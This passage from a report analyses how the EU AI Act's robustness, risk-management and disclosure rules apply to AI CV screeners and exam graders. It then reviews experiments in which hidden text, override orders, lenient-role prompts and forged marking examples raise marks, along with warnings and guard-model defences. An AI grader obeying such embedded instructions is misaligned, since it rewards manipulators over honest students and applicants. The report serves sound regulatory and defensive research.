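Invisible false keywords are a little harder to fit under paragraph 5, because they don't give the model an instruction, and a model that counts "Python" in a CV as a skill is working as intended. However, paragraph 5 refers to vulnerabilities of the system, which includes the software that extracts text from the file and passes on words the recruiter cannot see. The provider can correct this by comparing the extracted text with the visible page. Invisible keywords that are true exploit the same weakness, but they may give the screener a more accurate picture of the applicant,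 so the accuracy duty gives less reason to object to them.

An exaggeration in the visible text of an application usually falls outside paragraph 5. If an applicant who managed three people claims to have managed 12, a human recruiter would probably believe it too. The applicant has lied to the employer but has not exploited a vulnerability in the screener. Article 15 cannot reasonably require the provider to verify every applicant's career history, which employers can check through references and interviews.

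Some exaggeration contains no facts, like the sentence of plain praise that Baxi and colleagues tested. A screener that raises a candidate's score because of such a sentence has made an error. Boasting is hard to call an attack, but paragraphs 1 and 4 still apply. A provider should therefore include such sentences in its tests, even if it never treats them as misconduct.

### How much resistance is appropriate

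Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of performance. Article 15(5) requires defences appropriate to the circumstances and risks, and measures against particular attacks only "where appropriate". The article doesn't specify whether an attack success rate of 1% is acceptable, or which attacks to include when measuring it. The choice of attacks matters because an attacker who copies a line from TikTok is easier to resist than one who knows the defence and has spent a week working around it.

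"Where appropriate" can sensibly excuse a provider from measures its system has little need for. For example, a provider that does not train its screener on applicants' CVs has little need for measures against applicants who try to poison its training data. But it would struggle to justify having no measures against manipulated inputs, since strangers with an interest in the result write everything the screener assesses.

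Under Recital 74, the level should reflect the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the duty changes over time. If most competent providers remove invisible text before scoring, one that doesn't will struggle to call its system appropriate. Cost also matters. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) compares the Act's approach with the safety-regulation principle that companies must reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Removing white text is cheap, so this principle would require it almost everywhere. It could also require three separate models to mark every answer when a grader decides university admission, but might not require that of a practice-test company.

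*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers write down their reasons as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and records objections. The provider of a grader might claim that hidden instructions do not raise marks, explain that its software removes invisible text, and attach the results of paired tests. One objection would be that the filter misses visible instructions. The provider would then have to add another defence or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

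### Whether the article is too vague

Tamponi and colleagues argue that Article 15 leaves robustness underspecified because it sets general goals without metrics or thresholds. They say a claim that a system is robust must specify which part of its performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. Developers of self-driving cars have to consider deliberate attempts to fool the system, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not. For a screener, the part that should stay stable could be an applicant's score, rank or presence on the shortlist. The choice affects the test result because a hidden instruction that raises a score from 70 to 74 may still leave an applicant in 50th place off the shortlist, but it may get an applicant in 21st place an interview.

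Nolte and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through legal analysis. They want standards to explain how the Act's paragraphs relate to each other and what its terms mean, including the difference between "resilient" and "as resilient as possible".

The usual reason for keeping numbers out of Article 15 and leaving the levels to technical standards is a good one. The Act covers every sector, and a limit that suits a grader would make no sense for a medical device. Lawmakers also cannot amend the Act each time someone invents a new attack. Tamponi and colleagues accept that Article 15's generality is consistent with the Act's design, but they object that the planned standards are general too. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that providers can update. Without something of this kind, each provider of a screener will have to decide for itself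 how much manipulation is too much. Under Punzi and colleagues' checklist, for example, providers have to choose and justify a numerical threshold for an appropriate level of robustness, because the checklist cannot supply one.

### How Article 9 makes the duty testable

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and keep the results up to date. Manipulated CVs and exam answers are now a known risk, so a provider can no longer plausibly say that it did not foresee them.

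Such manipulation does not fit neatly under the Act's rules on "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines that term as using a system in a way that departs from its intended purpose. An employer who runs a manipulated CV through a screener is using the screener as intended, and the applicant may not be "using" it at all. The provider must still address the risk, because Article 9 also covers risks that arise during intended use. Article 9 excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but a provider can reduce this one in both ways.

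Providers must first try to eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate and inform deployers about them. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and Teichmann argues that nobody should deploy the system if it is not. For a school grader, the provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18.

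Article 9(8) is the part that comes closest to prescribing a test. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit its purpose. Article 9(6) adds that the testing must ensure that the system meets the Act's other technical requirements, which include Article 15. In Li and colleagues' notation, where *x* is the text a student adds to an answer, the provider of a grader could write the requirement as:

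P[f(q, a + x, r) > f(q, a, r)] ≤ τ

This means that the probability of a higher mark after manipulation must not exceed a limit, τ. The provider also has to say which answers and manipulations it will test, because the probability is undefined without them. A grader may give the same answer slightly different marks on different runs, so the provider needs to separate the effect of the manipulation from this variation.

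The Act does not set the threshold τ, but it requires the provider to choose one before testing. A provider that sets a limit of 2% and then measures 9% has failed its own test. It can improve the grader and test again, but it cannot raise the limit to 10% to pass. If it had chosen 10% at the start, an authority would have to show that the limit itself was inappropriate for an exam, which is harder to establish than a failed test.

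Article 9 applies throughout the system's life, so a test before release is not enough. Punzi and colleagues' checklist covers whether providers run automated attacks against their own systems, how often, and who is responsible. It also covers how they deal with failures in third-party systems, such as failures after an update to the language model behind a screener.

### What Article 13 makes providers disclose

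Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested the system against and that deployers can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Article 15(3) mentions only accuracy, so the duty to disclose robustness and cybersecurity comes from Article 13.

Stating only that a screener is "robust against prompt injection" would not meet this requirement. A useful entry would give the version tested, the date, the kinds of manipulation, the attack success rate, the threshold and what the provider did not test. If the provider tested only English CVs, for example, an employer that receives applications in Polish needs to know. A provider that has never tested for manipulation has no tested level to report, and any buyer who checks the instructions for one should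 see that it is missing.

The instructions must also cover circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk and describe the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires. Punzi and colleagues go further and ask whether the instructions explain what to do when robustness falls, how much work this involves, and whether the provider has checked that deployers can do it. Telling a recruiter to "check for manipulation" is of little use if the screener shows only a score and the recruiter has 2,000 CVs to review.

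Disclosing a detailed list of successful attacks would also help applicants who want to manipulate the system. Article 13 does not require providers to include the attack text, and they can describe each weakness by its type and effect. The instructions go to deployers, and Article 13 gives applicants no right to see them, whether they might exploit a weakness or lose a place because of it.

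## What technical standards add and how conformity is shown

Article 15 leaves providers to decide how much resistance to manipulation is appropriate and how to measure it. Technical standards could narrow that choice, and the AI Act gives legal weight to one kind, the harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must show another way that its grader or screener complies.

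### From request to presumption

The process starts with a standardisation request from the Commission. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards bodies, for standards to support the high-risk rules. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards body, and Commission officials attend its meetings but do no drafting, according to the Commission's FAQ on the standards.

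When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC submit it to public enquiry. Anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A teachers' union could use the enquiry to ask for tests with hidden text. The national members normally hold a formal vote next, and the standard is then published.

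After a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, but not before, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. An authority that considers a screener too easy to manipulate has to prove that it does not conform.

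EN 18286, which sets out the quality management system a provider needs, is the only AI Act standard so far to have been published and cited by the Commission. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. The standard supports Article 17, which deals with the provider's procedures, so it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. A company can have exemplary procedures and still have a screener that obeys instructions hidden in white text.

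### If the standards come late

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures their technical boards had meanwhile adopted. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft approved at enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then address enquiry comments in the next version. If someone commented that a draft overlooked hidden keywords, the first edition could therefore still be published with that gap.

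The boards presented these measures as exceptional and temporary, but the measures give a small group more influence over documents with legal effect. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Under Article 41, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable period. Following these specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. However, providers that choose another method must justify it as at least equivalent, which they need not do when they depart from a harmonised standard. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any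 common specifications for Article 15. The missed deadlines meet the first condition, but the second is harder to establish while drafts are still moving forward.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, could still be ready before the high-risk duties begin. iTeh Standards' catalogue record, *prEN 18282*, shows that the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 and gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The Commission took about 11 weeks to cite EN 18286, which covers management procedures, after CEN-CENELEC announced it. At the same pace, it would cite the cybersecurity standard around the end of March 2027, eight months before the duties begin. That would leave little time to redesign a grader that fails, and the Commission may need longer to review a standard about attacks than one about management procedures.

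### Where each text stands

The table combines the October update from European Parliament Research with Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's standards portal, and the records of individual drafts. ISO and IEC are the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. ETSI is the third European standards organisation, but the Commission did not send it this request.

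| Text | Latest recorded stage | What it offers against manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | At enquiry since May 2026 | Defines prompt injection; has clauses on adversarial testing and acceptance criteria |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Submitted to enquiry in May 2026 | A general process for managing risks |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | In development | Requirements and guidance on accuracy |
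| EN 18286, quality management | Published and cited | Rules for the provider's organisation, with no attack test for the system |
| ISO/IEC 23282, language systems | In development | Methods for evaluating accuracy |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series, neural networks | Published | Methods for assessing robustness, including mathematical proof |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, testing of AI | In development | Test methods for AI in general |
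| ETSI EN 304 223, AI security | Published | Names indirect prompt injection; sets baseline security requirements |

None of the published texts sets a maximum attack success rate for a grader or screener. The international standards do not by themselves create a presumption of conformity, but CEN and CENELEC can adopt them as European standards, which the Commission can then cite.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that international standards on AI risk mostly protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. A company selling a screener may see a manipulated CV as a threat to its reputation, but the Act also requires it to consider the honest applicant who loses an interview.

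Robustness is the hardest subject to find in the European programme. In November 2025 Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229-2 as the draft on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 its list used that number for transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now places accuracy in a fourth part. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the record from Germany's standards body DIN, still has the old title above a summary about transparency. The Commission asked for a separate part on robustness, but none of these records shows one. Because "18229-2" can refer to two subjects, a buyer should check the title and date of any standard a provider claims to follow.

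### What the cybersecurity draft covers

JTC 21's prEN 18282 distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker gives the system instructions while interacting with it. In indirect injection, the attacker embeds them in data the system processes later, such as a document. A hidden instruction in a CV is clearly indirect. When a student types one into an online exam, the injection is closer to direct, though the effect on the grader may be the same.

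Both definitions of prompt injection require instructions, so they don't cover an invisible list of skills, the most common manipulation in Zhang and colleagues' CVs. The draft's term "model evasion" could cover such a list, because it includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider that used only the prompt injection definitions could leave these lists out of its tests.

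The draft is also somewhat unclear about who counts as an attacker. Its introduction uses Article 15's phrase "unauthorized third parties", but its definition of cybersecurity uses "malicious third parties", from Recital 76. A standard cannot narrow the law it supports, so this wording gives a provider no new reason to exclude applicants from the possible attackers.

JTC 21's table of contents has separate headings for prevention, detection and response for data poisoning and several other attacks. Threats to generative models, including language models, get about a page at most and no such breakdown. The chapter on testing covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. That assumption matters for graders because a student who knows only the final mark is less able to manipulate the grader than one who has studied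 the filter.

The draft's clause on acceptance criteria is unlikely to set a universal pass mark. The clause shares a page with clauses on two other kinds of testing and the start of the documentation chapter, which leaves little room for separate limits for exam graders, screeners and power-grid software. The introduction also states that providers cannot eliminate every risk, and it allows them to replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable if they justify the alternatives.

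JRC expected the standards to work this way. According to its brief, they may not be able to prescribe accuracy thresholds, or a way of measuring robustness, for every system, and should instead set criteria that make providers' own choices "demonstrably appropriate". If a standard only required a provider to choose and justify a limit, the provider could claim the presumption of conformity for a grader with a generous limit. An authority would then have to show that the provider had misapplied the criteria for choosing the limit, which would be difficult if the criteria were vague.

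### Why small changes are the wrong model for written answers

Much robustness research began with images and other numerical data. An attacker changes each pixel slightly, the picture looks the same to a person, and the system misclassifies it. The draft follows this model when it defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" and gives noise patterns in images as its example. In mathematical terms, a system with score *f* is robust around an input *a* if:

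|f(a′) − f(a)| ≤ δ for every a′ with d(a, a′) ≤ ε

Here *a′* is the altered input, *d* is the distance between the two inputs, ε is the largest input change considered, and δ is the largest acceptable change in the score. For an image, ε might allow each pixel to become slightly brighter or darker. The output must then stay nearly the same for every image altered within that limit.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series includes methods for checking properties like this one. Part 1 gives an overview of existing methods, according to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*. The original report dates from 2021, a year before the term "prompt injection" came into use. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove a property mathematically instead of sampling cases. A proof is stronger than a test because it covers every input within the chosen distance, but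 it doesn't apply to inputs beyond that distance.

The distance between two submissions is a poor guide to whether their marks should differ. Suppose a student writes that a price increase reduces demand. Replacing "reduces" with "raises" changes one word but makes the answer wrong, so the mark should fall. Adding 1,500 characters of invisible text changes the file far more, but the mark should stay the same. With a small ε, the mark would have to stay the same in the first case, and the second case would not be covered. An ε large enough to include the hidden text would also include thousands of different answers that deserve different marks.

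Measuring distance between the vectors that represent the text doesn't solve this. A tiny change to a word's vector usually produces a point that matches no word a student could type, and sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. Small-change tests are still useful for spelling mistakes and scanning errors, which should have little effect on a grader's marks. To test for manipulation, the provider has to define changes by what they do, such as adding an instruction to the grader or a forged marking example, and compare the marks with and without them.

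### Cybersecurity certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

Under Article 42, a high-risk system can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, even if it does not follow the standards for the AI Act. The Commission must have cited the scheme in the Official Journal, and the presumption extends only to what the certificate covers. A certificate for encryption and access control would show that outsiders cannot easily alter a stored CV, but not how the screener handles an instruction the applicant put in it.

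The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, offers a similar route. According to Recital 77 of the AI Act, which Punzi and colleagues include in their toolkit, a high-risk system covered by both laws can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by fulfilling those of the Cyber Resilience Act. The risk assessment must still consider attacks specific to AI and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights, so a general security audit that leaves out manipulated CVs would be incomplete.

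This route may be unavailable for some screeners and graders, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements and may not cover a service that customers use entirely through a website. The supporting standards are also at an early stage. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

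Neither route covers accuracy or robustness. If a court decided that applicants are not unauthorised third parties and assessed their hidden text under Article 15(4), a cybersecurity certificate would not give the provider a presumption of conformity with that paragraph.

### The provider assesses itself

Article 43 requires providers of AI systems for the education and employment uses in Annex III to follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which involves no outside body. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 and uses the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements. It also checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation.

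If the system meets the requirements, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. The provider can do this without applying a harmonised standard, but then the system is not presumed to conform. A substantial modification, which could include replacing the language model behind a screener, requires a new conformity assessment.

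Self-assessment has practical advantages. A provider can repeat its tests whenever the model or the prompt changes, while an outside assessor might see the system once. Few outside assessors are likely to have much experience with manipulated exam answers, and waiting for an assessor could delay an urgent fix.

But the provider also chooses the attacks, sets the limit, runs the test and judges the result, and it has a commercial interest in passing. It could test a screener against a single crude command, report truthfully that the command failed every time, and never try a hidden list of skills. An authority could discover this from the documentation, but it needs a reason to look, and the applicants who lose places will rarely be able to give it one. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses through a delegated act. Until it does, whether an authority can detect a weak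 test depends largely on how specific the provider's documentation is.

### What the technical file must hold

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For a grader or screener that people may manipulate, the most relevant are:

- the system's intended purpose, version and design, including how the provider uses components from other companies;
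- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, such as whether the system reads a PDF's text layer or an image of the page;
- the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why those metrics are suitable;
- the test logs and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible;
- the cybersecurity measures, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after release;
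- the harmonised standards the provider has followed or, if there are none, a detailed description of what it did instead.

The last item currently affects every provider, because no harmonised standard covers Article 15. A provider could list the ETSI standard or a published ISO/IEC document as support, but would still have to explain why its own measures are enough.

The requirement for "all test reports" should stop a provider from filing only its best result. If a grader fails a test in March and passes a revised test in May, both reports belong in the file. Authorities can request the file and check whether the provider improved the grader or only replaced the difficult attacks with easier ones. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish the file or show it to students and applicants.

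Punzi and colleagues turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items with 488 guiding questions. They designed the toolkit for a demanding case: a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model without further training. The questions cover topics such as which attackers the provider has identified and how it checks bought-in components. The toolkit also suggests evidence for each kind of answer. For example, a provider could file its prompt templates and the results of ablation tests, which remove one feature of a CV at a time and measure the effect on the score.

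Ablation tests work on closed models because they need only inputs and outputs. They can also reveal some data injection, for example when deleting an invisible skills list lowers the score. But the toolkit only collects evidence, and a provider could answer all 488 questions about a screener that is easy to manipulate. The researchers have yet to evaluate it with companies that use such a pipeline.

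### What a provider cannot learn about a bought-in model

Punzi and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to two annexes of the AI Act. Annex XI describes the full technical documentation that the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, including the model's training methods and the reasons for important design choices. Companies that build on the model receive only the information in Annex XII, a shorter and more general account of the model, its development and the origin of its data. This information is also subject to trade secret protection.

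A company selling a screener may therefore not learn which attacks the developer trained the model to resist. For the most capable models, Annex XI also covers the developer's adversarial testing. An authority could read that account, but the company that must sign the declaration of conformity could not. The difference is justifiable because authorities have supervisory duties and a developer has good reason to keep detailed attack results from thousands of customers. But the company selling the screener must still prove more than it can with the information it receives.

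An open model, whose parameters anyone can download, solves part of the problem because the provider can inspect its internal calculations, keep a fixed version and rerun the same tests after each change. The provider may still know little about the training data, and access to the parameters does not explain why a model followed a hidden sentence. Punzi and colleagues note that closed models remain common, partly because companies see them as more capable and reliable.

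Voluntary disclosure helps only a little. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a form in which developers record a model's intended uses, known limitations and integration requirements. But the form largely keeps to the division between the two annexes, and developers don't have to sign the code.

Article 25(4) therefore requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. In a useful contract for a screener, the supplier would promise notice before the model changes, continued access to the tested version while the provider repeats its tests, and a summary of known weaknesses to prompt injection. The contract should also let the provider send manipulated CVs to the model, since the supplier's terms might otherwise treat this as abuse. A small recruitment company has little power to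 negotiate such terms with a large developer. The AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not yet published them.

Without such a contract, a provider must rely on tests of the finished system. The JRC recommends defining security objectives mainly for the whole system, especially where protection inside a component cannot be perfect. For example, a provider can add the same hidden instruction to 200 CVs and count how many scores rise. If only three do, the provider can record that result in its technical file, but it cannot explain those three cases or assume the next version of the model will perform the same way.

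## Experiments on manipulating AI graders

Researchers have tested AI graders by having them mark the same answers with and without added text. In the most detailed test, from June 2026, Li and colleagues assume a student who must prepare the manipulation before the exam without knowing the questions or the rubric.

The experiment used 30 questions from artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each question. Five models graded them: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received the rubric and a reference answer, and had to reason before giving a score. The researchers repeated each grading five times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of random variation.

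### Three attacks for an unknown exam

The simplest attack is a direct order to the grader, which the researchers wrote by hand in five versions. Some tell the grader that the rubric has changed, that any answer now counts as correct, or that a trivial question has replaced the real one. Others tell it to give full marks or to act as a lenient teacher.

In the second attack, another language model, a version of Gemma 4 with weakened safety training, wrote the text. It proposed a sentence, received the change in Gemini 3 Flash's marks on 20 practice answers, and tried again. A student who can submit only once couldn't do this during an exam, but could do it at home on a similar model. This attack worked less well than the handwritten orders, probably because the attacking model received only scores, which don't show why an attempt failed.

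The third attack consists of the 32 forged marking examples described earlier. In one, a blank answer receives full marks and praise for its technical content. The examples contain no instructions to the grader, which makes them harder for a filter to recognise.

### Success rates and score gains

The attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. This average weights every combination of model, attack and subject equally, so it depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Claude's average was about 18% and Llama's about 81%. If a second model as resistant as Claude had replaced Llama, the overall average would have been about 44%.

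A direct order raised the mark of every answer that Llama graded, by an average of 40% to 83% of the available marks depending on the subject. For GPT-5-mini, the average gain was 12% to 43%. The success rate alone does not show how much an order changes the marks. Direct orders worked on Gemini 84% to 91% of the time in all four subjects, but the average gain ranged from 20% to 76% of the available marks, or from 4 to about 15 extra marks on a 20-mark question.

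Direct orders and machine-written attacks failed against Claude in at least 90% of cases, and in some subjects they slightly lowered the marks it gave. But forged examples raised its marks 47% of the time on average, and 72% of the time for essays. A provider that tested a Claude-based grader only with direct orders would have concluded that it was nearly immune to manipulation.

Some of the lowest rates may reflect random variation, which a test has to allow for. When Claude marked essays with a direct order attached, 9% of the marks rose, but the average mark barely changed.

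Li and colleagues' conclusions don't always match their tables. They call forged examples the strongest attack, but these worked best only on Claude and Qwen, while direct orders worked better on the other three models. They also write that commercial models generally resist attacks better than open ones, yet direct orders succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini, a commercial model, and 60% of the time against Qwen, a much smaller open one.

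### Warnings and guard models

The researchers then tried two defences that need no retraining. The first was a warning in the grader's prompt, in several versions. One version used a form of channel separation, putting markers around the student's answer and telling the model to treat everything inside them as material to judge, not as instructions. Another listed common tricks for the grader to ignore, and a third repeated at the end of the prompt that only the official rubric counts. The second defence was a guard model, PIGuard, which screened each answer before grading.

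The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the four subjects.

| Grader | Direct order, no defence | Direct order, warning | Direct order, guard model | Forged examples, warning | Forged examples, guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
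| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

With warnings, the average success rate across all three attacks stayed above 30% for every grader except Claude. Li and colleagues report that warnings reduced the success of both direct orders and forged examples, but GPT-5-mini is an exception in their tables. The success rate against it rose from about 60% to 73% for forged examples and from about 30% to 41% for machine-written attacks, which cancelled out the improvement against direct orders. The researchers don't explain the increases. Warnings changed honest students' marks by less than 1% of the scale on average.

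The position of a warning may matter. Li and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen, the only model they examined this way, gave each sentence while grading. Attention is the weight the model gives to one part of the text when it processes another. The markers, which came before the student's answer, cut attention to a direct order by 54.5%, while the two warnings that came after the answer cut it by roughly 28% and 32%. This fits the idea that instructions on how to treat a text should come before it, but attention is only indirect evidence of what determines a mark.

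The guard model, PIGuard, worked much better than warnings, although 15% to 23% of the forged-example attacks still succeeded. (The lowest rate is above 15% in the paper's text but 14.8% in its table.) As before, the averages leave out differences between subjects. PIGuard caught almost every direct order in three subjects but missed about a quarter of those in essays. In one subject, it missed roughly half of the forged examples. A second guard model, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of direct orders but only 3% of forged examples.

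False alarms were rare. When the attacks were direct orders, 99.6% of PIGuard's flags were correct, but about half of the answers in that test contained an attack, far more than in a real exam. If 10 out of 1,000 answers contained a direct order, the same error rates would produce about nine correct flags and four false ones.

The guard results are also optimistic in two ways. Li and colleagues assumed that every flagged answer would get the mark it would have received without the manipulation, but in practice a school would have to remove the added text or mark the answer by hand. They also didn't test adaptive attackers, who know about a defence and change their attacks to get past it.

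### The Estonian exam essays

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, using the essays from a 2024 national trial in Estonia, which is moving its school-leaving exams onto computers. The researchers mainly studied whether language models could mark the essays as well as human examiners. They tested manipulation only briefly and describe that part as unsystematic.

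In one experiment, GPT-4.1 marked 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays on nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27. When a sentence claiming to override the marking instructions and demanding the top score was added to the end of each essay, all 100 marks rose, by 2 to 16 points. The average gain was 6.43 points, nearly a quarter of the scale.

A caption in the paper calls most of these gains small, which is hard to accept. GPT-4.1's average mark across the full set of ninth-grade essays was about 17.8, so a typical essay could gain only about 9 more points. If the 100 essays were typical, the added sentence raised their marks by about 70% of that. The gain was also more than twice the 2.94 points by which the model's marks usually differed from the human examiners' average. However, the prompt had no protection against manipulation, so this result is closer to a worst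 case than to the performance of a well-designed grader.

Karjus and colleagues conclude that language models can help mark state exams as long as humans make the final decision. They read the AI Act as ruling out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. They suggest either pairing one human examiner with one machine or letting the machine mark everything first, so humans can concentrate on borderline and disputed essays. They expect a human in the process would probably catch a manipulation, but they didn't test this.

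The first arrangement would protect better than the second. Estonia's upper secondary exam currently uses two human examiners, averages their marks, and brings in a third if they differ by more than 30%. If that means 30% of the maximum, the threshold on a 27-point scale is 8.1 points. A gain of 6.43 points in one of the two marks would usually not trigger a third review, and the student would keep half of it in the average. But an examiner who reads the essay will see a sentence demanding full marks. Under the second arrangement, a human might never read the essay, because a very high mark is not borderline.

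The case for using these models at all is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Depending on the model, between 46% and 68% of total marks for ninth-grade essays fell within the range of the human marks, and between 36% and 55% did for twelfth-grade essays. Karjus and colleagues nevertheless write that the machine's marks always stayed within that range.

### Why the student's gain is the right measure

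*GradingAttack* (2026), by a different team, Li, Liu and colleagues, tested seven older open models in early 2026. These graders only decided whether an answer was correct or incorrect. *GradingAttack* counts an attack as successful when the grader gives the verdict the attacker wanted, and adds a "camouflage" score that rewards attacks for leaving overall accuracy nearly unchanged. Li and colleagues, in their June study, criticise this work for measuring success only by the loss of grading accuracy, which is not quite accurate.

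With the settings the researchers chose, the camouflage score is

√ASR / (π √(k(1 − k)))

where ASR is the attack success rate and *k* is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it, capped at 0.99. The score rises as *k* approaches 1, as intended. But the formula is symmetrical, so it also rises as *k* approaches 0. An attack that destroyed 90% of the grader's accuracy would get as much credit for camouflage as one that destroyed 10%.

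Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a manipulation helps the student. It falls when a manipulation gets a wrong answer accepted, which helps the student, but also when it gets a correct answer rejected, which hurts the student. If the grader had wrongly rejected a good answer and the manipulation reverses this, the student gains and accuracy rises. *GradingAttack* found higher success rates when attackers tried to flip verdicts in both directions, but no student would try to have a correct answer marked wrong. A paired test avoids these problems.

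The success rates in *GradingAttack* also overstate what a student could do. An instruction to play a role in which the answer is correct worked 38% to 49% of the time on average across five sets of questions. In most of the tests, though, the instruction came at the end of the whole prompt, where students can't write. On questions from China's 2023 college entrance exam, it worked 49% of the time in that position, but 15% to 30% of the time when it came directly before the student's answer, directly after it, or both. A second attack added 20 tokens chosen by a search using the model's internal calculations, which a student wouldn't normally have access to, and it worked less often. Language models wrote the "student" answers in four of the five sets.

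The role-play order worked at least 98% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but less than 9% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that the instruction-trained Qwen models are more likely to comply with role-play. A provider can't avoid the problem by choosing a model that doesn't follow instructions, because graders need one that does.

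In programming assignments, students can also address the grader in code comments, which don't change what the program does. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25,000 submissions and more than 20 kinds of attack. It tested six models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on incorrect programs. The most effective attack gave the grader a lenient role. It succeeded about 88% of the time on average, with a maximum of 97.5% on GPT-4.1 Mini, and added almost 65 marks out of 100 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

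Sahoo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the mark was more than 15% above what the rubric justified. A lenient grader could give a bad program a mark that high without any manipulation. Counting any rise in the mark uses a different baseline, so these success rates are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Some attacks backfired. Appeals to supposed evidence, such as a claim that the program had passed all its tests, lowered Llama 3.2's marks by about 24 points on average.

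### From experiments to products

These experiments show that a language model with an ordinary grading prompt can be easy to manipulate. None of them tested a commercial grader, so they don't show how often manipulation would work on a particular one. The researchers wrote their own prompts, and a prompt's wording matters a great deal. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) had models mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best setup was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while two human examiners differed by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a strict grader raised the average error to 8 points or more for 14 of 17 open models, and three of those 14 stopped grading altogether.

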